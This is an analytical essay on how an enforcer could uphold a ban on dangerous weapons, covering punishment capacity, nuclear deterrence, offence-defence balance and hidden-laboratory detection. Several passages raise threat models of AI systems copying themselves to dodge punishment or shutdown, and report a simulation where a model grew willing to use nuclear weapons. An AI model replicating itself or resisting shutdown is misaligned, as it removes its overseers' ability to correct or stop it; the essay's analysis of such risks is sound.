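Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The Dynamics of Deterrence*, showed how an enforcer can escape the bad outcome without gaining any capacity. Kleiman, a crime policy researcher, explained the idea with a two-person example in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Al and Bob must each decide whether to obey a rule. Obeying costs $10, the penalty for disobeying is $15, and the authorities can punish only one person per round. If both disobey, each has a 50% chance of punishment, for an average cost of $7.50. Al chooses first and can work out that if he disobeys, Bob will too, so both disobey.

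Now the authorities announce that if both disobey, they will punish Al. Al is then certain to face a $15 penalty if he disobeys, so he pays the $10 and obeys. That leaves Bob as the only possible offender, so he would also be certain to be punished, and he obeys too. Nobody pays a penalty, and the authorities have no more capacity than before.

The same reasoning extends to the ten states. The enforcer publishes a ranked list of them and promises to punish the highest-ranked defector. The first state would lose 2 by defecting, so it complies. The second expects the first to comply, so it would be the highest-ranked defector if it defected, and it complies too. This continues down to the tenth. The enforcer needs capacity for only one punishment if it detects every defection and each state trusts all those above it to reason correctly.

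In practice, an enforcer can avoid relying on such a long chain of reasoning by using Kleiman and Kilmer's "dynamic concentration". The enforcer directs all available punishment at a small group until its members comply, then uses the freed capacity to add more people to the group. Their model suggests that this works better when the enforcer warns people first.

Speed can also partly replace capacity. In Jehiel and Leduc's main model, actors get the chance to defect at different, random times, and the enforcer chooses whom to punish at random from those who have already defected. A fast enforcer can punish the first defector before a second appears, so offenders don't accumulate and lower each other's risk of punishment. If defection is worthwhile only when many others join in, as with a protest movement, a fast enforcer that can punish only one actor may deter everyone.

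Fast punishment deters less when a banned weapon is worth having even if nobody else builds one, as is usually the case. Suppose the gain from defecting is 1, the penalty is 3.5 and the enforcer can punish only once. After three actors have defected, a fourth faces a one-in-four chance of punishment, an expected penalty of 0.875, so it defects and others follow. The enforcer therefore has good reason to act when the third defects. The third then faces an expected penalty of about 1.17, so it holds back. But the enforcer may have no reason to act sooner, in which case the first two can defect safely. An enforcer that could commit itself to punishing the first offender would deter them all.

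### Field tests in Peru and Hawaii

The closest field test of an announced order of punishment involved property taxes. *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang, 2024) reports an experiment run with Jesús María, a fairly wealthy district of Lima, Peru, that could order banks to seize money from only about 400 taxpayers a month. The researchers randomly divided 13,432 people who were late with their property taxes into two groups. In one group, the district sent legal notices to most people, as usual, and later seized money mainly from those who owed the most. In the other, it gave the 400 highest-ranked debtors a firm deadline, about six weeks away on average, and moved others up the list as people paid.

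The district issued almost the same number of seizure orders in each group, 531 under the usual practice and 533 under the new one. Over five months, it collected 9.2% more tax from the group with the announced order. After correcting for a few large payments, the researchers put the gain at 7.5%, and they estimated that a full-scale version would raise about 10% more. The district thus collected more with the same capacity, but the gain was much smaller than a switch from general defiance to general compliance would produce. Jesús María didn't have general defiance before the change, since most residents eventually pay.

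Taxpayers also behaved differently from the rational actors in the model. The district seldom followed up on its legal notices, yet they raised payments about as much as a firm deadline did. Kapon and colleagues threatened small groups directly instead of publishing one long list because, they note, people in laboratory games rarely reason more than two or three steps ahead. States have advisers and more time to think, but on a list of ten, the last state still has to trust the reasoning of the nine others.

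Kleiman pointed to HOPE, a probation programme in Hawaii, as evidence that enforcers could put these principles into practice. HOPE gave people on probation frequent random drug tests and a clear warning that each violation would bring a few days in jail. Hawken and Kleiman's *Managing Drug Involved Probationers With Swift and Certain Sanctions* reports a randomised trial of the programme. Compared with people on ordinary probation, those on HOPE failed far fewer drug tests, missed fewer appointments, were less likely to be arrested and spent only about a third as many days in prison.

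Other places couldn't reproduce most of this success. *Outcome findings from the HOPE demonstration field experiment* (Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2016) reports randomised trials with about 1,500 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage Over Conventional* (2018), 40% of the HOPE group were rearrested and 28% were convicted of a new offence, compared with 44% and 26% of those on ordinary probation. The researchers did not attribute either difference to the programme. The sites had generally followed the HOPE model closely, so poor execution doesn't easily explain the result.

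*Behavioral Science Critique of HOPE* reports that a trial with 400 high-risk people in Delaware also found little difference. In *Revisiting the effectiveness of HOPE/swift-certain-fair supervision programs*, Pattavina, Long and colleagues (2024) combined 24 evaluations of such programmes and found a very small reduction in reoffending. Nagin reports that estimates also shrank for Kleiman's other example, a crackdown on drug dealing in High Point, North Carolina, where researchers first found strikingly large effects and later far more modest ones.

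HOPE's failures cast doubt on whether swift and certain punishment for some violations deters others. They don't refute Kleiman and Kilmer's model, because HOPE didn't rank offenders in an announced order. In the four-state trial, 30% of the HOPE group missed a meeting with their probation officer, compared with 44% of the comparison group, and fewer failed to pay their fees. Probation officers notice every missed meeting and payment, but police don't notice every crime. People seem to have complied better where detection was nearly certain without becoming more law-abiding elsewhere. An enforcer could likewise get perfect compliance at the laboratories it inspects and have no effect on hidden ones.

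### When the assumptions fail

Imperfect detection limits what any amount of force can do. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 3, an enforcer that detects no more than a third of defections can't deter anyone, even if it can punish all ten states at once. Above that level, an enforcer that can punish only one state can still, in theory, deter them all by announcing the order in which it will punish defectors. If it can punish four but chooses at random among the defectors it detects, it has to detect about 39% of defections to rule out mass defection. Deterrence is harder still when the enforcer is unsure who is guilty, because a state can hide behind a neighbour that looks more suspicious.

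Some actors will defect whatever the threat. A single one can make an announced order of punishment fail, because punishing it uses up the capacity that deterred the others. Suppose each of ten states has a 15% chance of being undeterrable, and the enforcer can punish only one. The eighth state on the list complies only if it expects no state above it to defect. The chance of that is 32%, so it defects, and so do the two below it. If the enforcer can punish two states, even the tenth faces a 60% risk of punishment and complies.

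Jehiel and Leduc reach a similar result for agents that threats don't deter, which they call fearless. An enforcer that can't tell fearless agents from the rest needs more punishments than there are fearless agents. If it can identify them, it can leave them alone and threaten only those who respond. Leaving them alone may be tolerable for political protests or unpaid taxes, but a ban on engineered pathogens can't exempt the people most determined to make them. The enforcer has to stop those people by denial, which takes capacity beyond what it uses to deter everyone else.

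If defectors can coordinate, announcing an order of punishment loses its main advantage. Suppose the enforcer can punish only one state and all ten defect. The state at the top of the list loses 2, while the other nine gain 1 each, so those nine could compensate the first and still come out 7 ahead in total. To make joint defection unprofitable, the enforcer has to impose total penalties greater than the total gain of 10, which takes four punishments of 3, the same capacity it needed before announcing an order. One punishment is therefore enough only against states that can't make reliable deals with one another. Such deals are difficult when weapons programmes are secret, but close allies might manage them.

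AI defectors could fit several of these assumptions poorly at once. If ten AI systems each made nine copies of themselves, and every copy could defect separately, the capacity needed to rule out mass defection would rise from 4 punishments to 34. Copies with the same goal wouldn't need a deal to share their losses, because the goal would be served just as well if one copy took the punishment and another finished the work. But an AI might follow the logic of an announced order through all ten steps, while most people would stop at two or three.

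Deletion may not be a penalty for an AI that doesn't value its own survival. The f in Becker's condition is then close to zero, and even certain punishment won't outweigh the gain. The enforcer could threaten something the system does value, such as the success of its other projects, or threaten the companies that supply its chips and electricity. If the system has nothing else to lose and no one can control it, the enforcer has to find its copies and shut down the machines running them before the copies finish the weapon.

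## Rivals that can retaliate

An enforcer strong enough to punish a state may not dare to if the state can do terrible harm in return. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny fraction of its wealth. The political scientist James Fearon argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that before nuclear weapons, such a state would have been nearly helpless against a determined major power unless another major power protected it. Nuclear weapons now make North Korea quite secure against invasion without an ally's help. The United States' huge lead in warheads and soldiers hasn't given it any noticeable ability to make the regime stop building nuclear weapons.

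North Korea's security depends on a second strike, the ability to inflict unacceptable damage after being attacked. In a conventional war, a country usually has to defeat its enemy's forces before it can destroy the enemy's cities, but nuclear missiles can destroy those cities even if the forces are undefeated. Fearon therefore compares a serious confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. An enforcer might be strong enough to make a nuclear-armed state close a pathogen laboratory that its government hardly values, but not to make it give up the missiles that keep the government in power.

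### Expected damage after a first strike

An enforcer could try to escape this limit by destroying a state's nuclear weapons before the state can launch them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models that choice. The attack pays on average when

πV − (1 − π)D > I

Here π is the chance that the attack disarms the state, V is the gain if it does, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of attacking. If I is small, the gain must exceed (1 − π)/π times the damage. With a 90% chance of success, the gain must exceed a ninth of the damage. If the damage would be a thousand times the gain, the chance of success must exceed 99.9%.

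The formula treats retaliation as all or nothing, but a damaged arsenal can still do some harm, and missile defences may stop part of what remains. Suppose a state launches 100 warheads and the enforcer's defences have a 99% chance of stopping each one. If the interceptions succeed or fail independently, the chance that no warhead gets through is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. On average one gets through, and there is an 8% chance that three or more do. To have a 99% chance of stopping all 100, the defences would need a 99.99% chance of stopping each one, which means cutting their failure rate to a hundredth.

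A first strike and a missile defence can make up for each other's failures. The table shows what happens to a state with 300 warheads.

| Destroyed before launch | Warheads left | Stopped in flight | Average number that hit | Chance that none hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | 0% | 15 | 0% |
| 0% | 300 | 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 95% | 15 | 90% | 1.5 | 21% |
| 99% | 3 | 90% | 0.3 | 73% |
| 99% | 3 | 99% | 0.03 | 97% |

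An enforcer could double its army without changing any figure in the table, unless the larger army helped it find weapons or shoot down missiles. But the state can change the figures by building more warheads. With 3,000 instead of 300, the chance in the last row falls from 97% to 74%.

Failures may not be independent. If one hidden flaw determines whether the defences stop all 100 warheads or none, 99% reliability still means an average of one hit, but there is a 99% chance that none hit and a 1% chance that all 100 do. Overlooking a submarine would have a similar effect, since a single one could carry as many as 200 warheads, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours.

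The enforcer would also have to trust its own estimate of a disarming strike's chance of success. Such a strike depends on thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse under real conditions, and Fearon doubts that even a very advanced AI could make that estimate reliably. If there is a 5% chance that the planners have missed a flaw that would make the strike fail, its chance of success can't exceed 95%.

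Even with a correct estimate, an enforcer has to decide how much damage is too much. Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought. Most academic theorists hold that if a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal got through, the devastation would be so great that destroying the rest would hardly count as an advantage. The American government has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that being able to limit damage makes its threats more believable. For an enforcer, the answer depends partly on what it is trying to prevent. A risk that it shouldn't take over a minor breach of the rules might be reasonable to stop a pathogen that could kill a billion people.

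### The American atomic monopoly

Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. Japan surrendered within days of the second atomic bombing, although the Soviet Union had also just declared war on it. After that, the monopoly produced few clear results. Communists backed by Moscow took control of most of eastern Europe. In June 1948, Soviet forces closed the land routes to West Berlin, and the United States responded by flying in supplies and sending B-29 bombers to Britain. B-29s had attacked Hiroshima, but the ones sent to Britain lacked the modifications needed to carry atomic bombs. Stalin let the supply flights continue and ended the blockade after eleven months. Fear of the bomb may have restrained him, but the airlift was also succeeding.

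Having an atomic monopoly also didn't enable the United States to keep it. The Soviet Union turned down an American plan for international control of atomic energy and built a bomb in four years. An enforcer whose only task was to keep other countries from getting atomic weapons would have failed, even though it alone had them.

One reason was that the United States had few bombs, about nine in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949, a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. The committee did not expect the attack to force a Soviet surrender or to keep the Soviet army from advancing quickly into western Europe. This supports the point in the reading group's debate that the Soviet Union could have survived the loss of a few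 cities. It also shows that a state can retaliate without nuclear weapons, since the Soviet army could do little to American cities but could threaten the countries that the United States had promised to protect.

American leaders were also unwilling to use the advantage they had. Winter-Levy says they didn't think the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and they didn't want to start another war or look like the aggressor. The episode is evidence against the idea that a state with a unique weapon automatically controls what its rivals do, but it can't show whether a more ruthless government would have succeeded in disarming the Soviet Union, because the United States never tried.

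A test with AI systems also suggests that willingness to use nuclear weapons matters. In the simulated crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a nuclear advantage of 57% to 43% over other leading models, yet it won none of its open-ended contests because its opponents had concluded that it wouldn't use the weapons. When the simulation set a deadline, GPT-5.2 became willing to use them and won 75% of the time. The advantage was small and nobody's life was at risk, so the result is weak evidence of how much superiority is worth. But it suggests that rivals could ignore threats from an enforcer known for restraint. Designing the enforcer to be willing to start a nuclear war would endanger everyone.

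### Whether nuclear superiority wins crises

Researchers who have studied the longer historical record disagree about whether a larger arsenal helps. Kroenig (2013) contrasts the view that the side with the larger arsenal wins a nuclear crisis (nuclear superiority) with the view that the side more willing to risk nuclear war wins (the balance of resolve). Kroenig combines the two by arguing that superiority gives leaders more resolve. A statistical analysis of 52 pairings of nuclear-armed opponents in crises, in Kroenig's *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, found that the superior state was over ten times more likely than the inferior one to achieve its basic goals.

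*Survivability not Superiority* reports a reanalysis that undermines this result. Kroenig had used a probit regression, which estimates how each of several factors changes the probability of an outcome, and had accounted for the two sides' conventional strength, their second-strike capabilities and how much was at stake. In the reanalysis, the link between superiority and victory didn't hold under other reasonable ways of coding the cases and setting up the model. With only 52 pairings, some of them from the same crisis, a few coding decisions can greatly affect the result. The reanalysis instead linked success to having an assured second strike.

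Kroenig's explanation depends partly on a superior state being able to signal that it would kill more of its opponent's people than it would lose of its own. In a roundtable published by H-Diplo/ISSF, Charles Glaser, a scholar of nuclear strategy, replied that this doesn't overcome the older analysis of mutual destruction. In that analysis, a government that would lose its largest cities gains little from knowing that its enemy would lose even more.

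Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. These are military threats meant to make an opponent change what it is doing or give something up. Nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed with them than other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for conquering territory, and that using them to punish an opponent would badly damage a state's own interests. They accept that the weapons may still help with deterrence.

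The two sets of results don't directly contradict each other, because Kroenig compared nuclear-armed opponents with arsenals of different sizes, while Sechser and Fuhrmann compared threats from states with and without nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann's result is especially relevant to an enforcer that has to make a state dismantle a weapon it already owns (compellence) rather than keep it from starting to build one (deterrence). The result might not apply to an enforcer that could disable a single laboratory without killing anyone, because it could punish a state in a limited way and with little harm to itself, which nuclear weapons don't allow.

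Both camps may also have drawn the wrong lesson from their data. Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, point out that a state that expects to lose a crisis can often back out early, so the crises that continue are between well-matched opponents, and knowing their arsenals in advance doesn't help predict who will win. This could hide a real effect of superiority, since the weakest opponents would have given way before anyone recorded a crisis. There have also been few explicit nuclear threats. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, Dan Reiter counted only 19 behind the conclusions of a later book by Sechser and Fuhrmann, who thought such threats seemed to have influenced events in two important cases. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) adds that different crises work in different ways, which would explain why studies have found large effects,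 small ones and none. These studies don't show how many more warheads than its rivals an enforcer would need, or whether having more would help at all.

### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

If an enforcer could take away a state's second strike, ratios of strength would matter again. Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to do this: destroy all its weapons in a first strike, disable the command system so that nobody can order a launch, or build a missile defence good enough to stop whatever remains.

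Several writers expect a large lead in AI to make this possible. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that the military advantage from superintelligence "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He imagined robot factories making thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested that if only one nation had superintelligence, its advantage might be as great as the Spanish had over the Aztecs. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* also expects that superintelligence could get around mutual assured destruction, but calls this "a high bar".

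Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, gives a more detailed argument. Pimpale thinks that cost, not physics, has protected nuclear arsenals so far. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. If AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork, an interceptor might cost only $100,000, and the side building missiles would run out first. Pimpale expects that AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s.

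The numbers don't quite support the conclusion. A tenfold saving would bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, but the example needs a hundredfold saving. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 31% to 51% of their money on manufacturing and launches and the rest on research and administration. If AI made all the research and administration free, total costs would fall only to between a third and a half of their current level. A tenfold saving would require cutting the remaining costs by another 70% to 80%. Some of the remaining costs are for office work, and Pimpale expects larger savings in defence, where security rules and documentation add to prices. A much richer state could also win without a cost advantage. Still, the argument depends on AI making factories and materials cheaper, as well as research and office work.

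Submarines are probably the hardest weapons to find. Pimpale proposes using many radar satellites to detect the faint wakes that submarines leave on the surface, and laser satellites that could detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. Winter-Levy answers that the search covers tens of millions of square miles of noisy water, that drones have limited endurance, and that a state can broadcast recordings of submarines to create false targets. The United States became good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Even then, it was never close to being able to destroy them all at once. Fearon reports a suggestion that states could move their submarines to large lakes such as Baikal or Superior, where hostile anti-submarine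 forces couldn't reach them.

Missile launchers on trucks look easier to find. AI is good at searching satellite images, and it could greatly reduce the area that an attacker has to bomb. But the launchers' owner can respond without advanced AI. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention netting over roads, dummy launchers and faster trucks.

They are least certain about attacks on command systems. The American system has more than 150 parts, and some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. AI-assisted hacking might still delay an order to launch, but a delay may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters that may tell their commanders what to do if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely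 to hack warning systems outright but could make their operators doubt what they see.

Missile defence would benefit most from the mass production that Aschenbrenner imagines. If each interceptor had a 50% chance of hitting, fourteen aimed at one warhead would have a 99.99% chance of stopping it, as long as their failures were independent. But a decoy that fools one interceptor may fool all fourteen, and decoys are cheap. Winter-Levy says the United States might spend $3.5 trillion over twenty years on a system that could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. A state can also bypass missile defences. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel very long distances, and Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities in advance.

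Time matters as much as technology in each of these contests. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that past military progress was slow enough for rivals to protect their second strikes, but that AI-driven progress might be too fast. Rivals would notice thousands of new satellites or interceptors and would have years to respond. They might not notice if the leader's AI suddenly got better at analysing data the leader already had, which Winter-Levy considers one of the more worrying possibilities.

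The sceptics also disagree about how firm the limits are. Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the US government, argues that combining all the sensor data needed for a disarming strike may be impossible for any computer. Winter-Levy doesn't go that far. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object more generally that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason not to call such disarmament impossible, but it doesn't show that it is likely, and an enforcer couldn't base a plan on it.

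*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) reports that a forthcoming work by Coates reviews the technical conditions and concludes that a state would probably not gain a decisive strategic advantage from being the only one with powerful AI. That seems right when the rival is Russia or any other state with many well-hidden weapons and time to adapt. It is less certain when the rival has a few dozen warheads or doesn't realise how far behind it has fallen.

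### An enforcer without cities

A government that attacks a nuclear power puts its own population at risk, but an enforcer made of software has no population and can run in many places at once. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An enforcer spread across many sites would be hard to destroy because some of them would probably survive an attack, which is also why a nuclear state is hard to disarm. If the enforcer runs at 200 sites and an attack has an independent 95% chance of destroying each one, ten sites survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all is about 1 in 29,000.

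That protection also depends on the sites failing independently. If they all run the same program, one piece of malicious code might disable every copy, and a copy of the files is useless without chips and electricity. Spreading the enforcer across more sites also makes it harder to shut down if it is faulty. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence that didn't want people to switch it off could easily spread copies of itself across the internet. Each extra site that helps the enforcer survive a defector's attack may therefore lower the maximum safe margin.

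Instead of attacking the enforcer's data centres, a nuclear-armed defector can threaten to destroy a city the enforcer protects unless it backs down, much as the Soviet army could threaten western Europe when it couldn't reach the United States. If the enforcer cares about the people in that city, the threat may work. If its designers make it ignore such threats, the defector can demand that the governments supplying the enforcer's electricity switch it off. An enforcer that neither cared about the city nor depended on those governments would be very hard to blackmail, but few people would want to live under it.

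The enforcer could try to protect the cities with missile defences, but a nuclear-armed state would see these as preparation for a first strike. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a leading military power might feel pressure to strike first if it expected others to develop an effective defence. An enforcer still under construction could be attacked for the same reason. States that didn't attack might instead let junior officers launch missiles, or plan to fire as soon as their sensors reported an attack. Both policies make an accidental war more likely.

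Some kinds of enforcement are still possible against a state that can retaliate, because the state's threat has to be believable too. A government that answered the sabotage of one laboratory with a nuclear attack would risk its own destruction. The enforcer has to estimate the chance that its action leads to nuclear war. If such a war would kill 50 million people and the banned pathogen would kill one million on average, sabotage saves lives only if its chance of causing the war is below 2%. Quietly disabling some equipment might keep the risk below that level when bombing the site would not, even for an enforcer a thousand times stronger than the state.

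## When one undetected defector is enough

An enforcer can coexist for decades with a government that has nuclear missiles, because a government that wants to survive has to consider the consequences of using them. A small group making an engineered pathogen may not care about its own survival. It needs no army or second strike, only enough time to finish before anyone finds it. The strength an enforcer needs against such groups depends on how few resources attack takes compared with defence, and on how many people could try.

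### Cheap attack and cheap defence

The offence-defence balance is the cost of a successful attack relative to the cost of a successful defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, trace the standard account to a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis. Jervis described the balance both by how much a side gets for its money when it attacks rather than defends and by how much it gains from moving first. Most later writers have kept only the first measure. If a state must spend $3 million to defeat an opponent that has spent $1 million on defence, they put the balance at 3 to 1.

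Suppose a rival uses 30 units of resources to attack something the enforcer protects. If the balance is 3 to 1, which favours defence, the enforcer needs 10 units to hold it off. If the balance is 1 to 3, which favours attack, the enforcer needs 90, so its required power margin over this rival is nine times as large even though the rival has no more resources. If the rival has 20 possible targets and the enforcer can't tell which one it will attack, the enforcer has to protect them all. It then needs 6.7 times the rival's resources when the balance favours defence and 60 times when it favours attack.

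Easier defence doesn't help an enforcer with every task. An enforcer that has to break into a fortified weapons site is the attacker, so whatever makes cities easier to protect may also make the site harder to seize.

Critics object that the balance has no agreed definition and can't be measured. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, answered by defining it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. This definition is harder to apply when nobody is trying to take territory. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people use the term for the temptation to attack, the amount of damage, the difficulty of an operation and several other things. It concludes that asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, because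 the goal is to shift it towards defence either way. The designers of an enforcer still have to ask this question separately for each weapon and target, because the answer could change the margin they need by a factor of nine or more.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* argues that states can be better off when attack gets easier, contrary to the common view. In its model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they pay for large armies and still fight large wars. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and small. This finding offers little reassurance about pathogens, because one that is easy to make is just as deadly.

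### What changes as both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the ratio of spending needed to win can change as both sides spend more, so $6 million may not beat $2 million even if $3 million beats $1 million. A wall along half a border is of little use because an invader can go round it, but a defender with twice the money can wall off the whole border. France didn't extend its Maginot Line of fortifications along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940.

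Their model of software flaws shows the effect in numbers. An attacker and a defender both search a program that contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds D and repairs them. Each flaw the attacker finds has a D/N chance of having been repaired, so the number that the attacker can still use is, on average,

A × (N − D) / N

The table applies this formula to a program with 100 flaws.

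| Flaws the attacker finds | Usable flaws if the defender finds equally many | Flaws the defender must find to leave one usable flaw on average | Lead the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50 | 25 to 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 9 to 1 |
| 50 | 25 | 98 | 2 to 1 |
| 90 | 9 | 99 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 99 | 1 to 1 |

If the two sides search equally hard, more searching helps the attacker up to the halfway point and the defender after that. The two sides mostly find different flaws when they search only a little, but with enough searching the defender finds nearly all of them, leaving few for the attacker to find.

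The lead the defender needs shrinks from 25-to-1 to none as the attacker improves, yet the defender's task hardly gets easier. Against any serious attacker, it has to find at least 90 of the 100 flaws. Its success depends much more on how much of the program it has covered than on how far it outmatches its opponent. The same is probably true of a search for hidden laboratories. If an enforcer watches only half of the possible sites, anyone who knows which ones are unwatched can use them.

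In the model, the two sides find flaws independently and nobody adds new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that AI tools might lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help the defender. A program that gains flaws faster than its makers repair them would never reach the safe end of the table.

Defence catches up with attack only if the defender can eventually cover every route. Missile defence probably can't do this, because interceptors would get in one another's way before there were enough to cover the sky. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for later work. Full coverage against pathogens might require clean air in every crowded building, or a vaccine within days for any new germ, and neither exists.

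### The vulnerable world hypothesis

An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government that understood the danger could ban nuclear physics research, but it couldn't explain the ban without spreading the secret, and the banned physicists would try to guess the reason. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide them. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live under strict surveillance without glass or electricity.

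Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial and some have been mixed or harmful, but none has been a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for more than a decade.

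The world is in the semi-anarchic default condition because states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and because no institution can reliably solve global problems that involve vital security interests. People's motives also vary widely, and Bostrom expects that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

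The general remedy Bostrom describes is much stronger preventive policing and global governance. If individuals could kill hundreds of millions of people with materials that anyone can get, protection would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, and in some cases the surveillance would have to be in place before anyone invented the weapon. Narrower measures could partly protect against biological threats. Governments could require background checks in some laboratories, license amateur genetic engineering, and limit DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine.

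Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson was more sceptical in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018). He doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

The general remedy carries a serious risk, because a tyrant would also want a system that can watch everyone. Suppose permanent tyranny would be as bad as devastation, and there is a 10% chance of a black ball that only worldwide surveillance could stop. The surveillance is then worth having only if its chance of producing a permanent tyranny is below 10%. Someone who puts the chance of a black ball at 1% should require that risk to be below 1%. Justifying the narrower measures takes much less confidence in the hypothesis, since monitoring a few DNA suppliers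 gives nobody control of the world. Governments could also try to find out who wants mass destruction and why, which might reduce the number of people they need to stop.

### How small risks add up

Suppose that 1,000 laboratories, companies and private groups are able to make a banned pathogen, and that each has a 0.1% chance per year of succeeding undetected. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

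1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If 1,000 actors each have an independent 0.1% chance per year of defecting undetected, the chance that at least one does so is about 63% in a year and more than 99% over five years. To bring the yearly figure down to 1%, the enforcer has to cut each actor's chance a hundredfold, to about 0.001%. Even a 1% yearly risk adds up to about 40% over 50 years.

The result would be the same even if the enforcer were a thousand times as strong as all these actors together. It could crush any group it found, but the 63% comes entirely from groups it doesn't find in time.

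Watching only the most dangerous actors isn't enough either. Suppose ten of the 1,000 have a 5% chance of succeeding each and the other 990 have a 0.05% chance each. The chance that at least one succeeds is again about 63%. If the enforcer stopped all ten dangerous actors, the chance that at least one of the others succeeded would still be 39%.

The actors' chances of success may not be independent. For example, if they all lacked the same piece of knowledge, most years would be safer than calculated, but many actors might succeed together once that knowledge leaked. In that case, the enforcer would have to keep the knowledge from spreading, because there might be no time to go after each group afterwards.

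### What the enforcer has to lead in

Against such threats, the enforcer most needs to be better at finding projects than defectors are at hiding them, and to find them before they are finished. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) studies a similar race in computer security, where an attacker has to get past several defences before anyone detects it. The chance of at least one breach depends on how fast the defender detects attacks relative to how fast attackers overcome each defence. A small change in this relative speed matters as much as an exponential change in the number of attacks.

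The hunt for laboratories can work in the same way. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 actors start a project each year, that a project takes 300 days, and that the enforcer has the same chance of noticing it each day. The chance that a project finishes unnoticed is e^(−300/t), where t is the average number of days the enforcer would take to notice a project that never ended. If t is 65, about 1% of projects finish unnoticed, and at least one does so in 63% of years. If the enforcer detects projects twice as fast, so that t is about 33, about one project in 10,000 finishes unnoticed, and the yearly risk falls to 1%.

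It would lose that gain if AI let defectors finish in 150 days instead of 300. The formula also assumes that every project leaves traces. If one in a thousand leaves none, a yearly risk of nearly 10% remains, however closely the enforcer watches.

A sensitive search also produces false alarms. Suppose one of the 1,000 laboratories is guilty, and a test detects 99% of guilty laboratories but wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. The test would probably flag the guilty laboratory, along with about ten innocent ones. An enforcer that bombed all of them would soon have no supporters. It needs a quick second check, such as a same-day visit by an inspector, which depends more on agreed access than on force.

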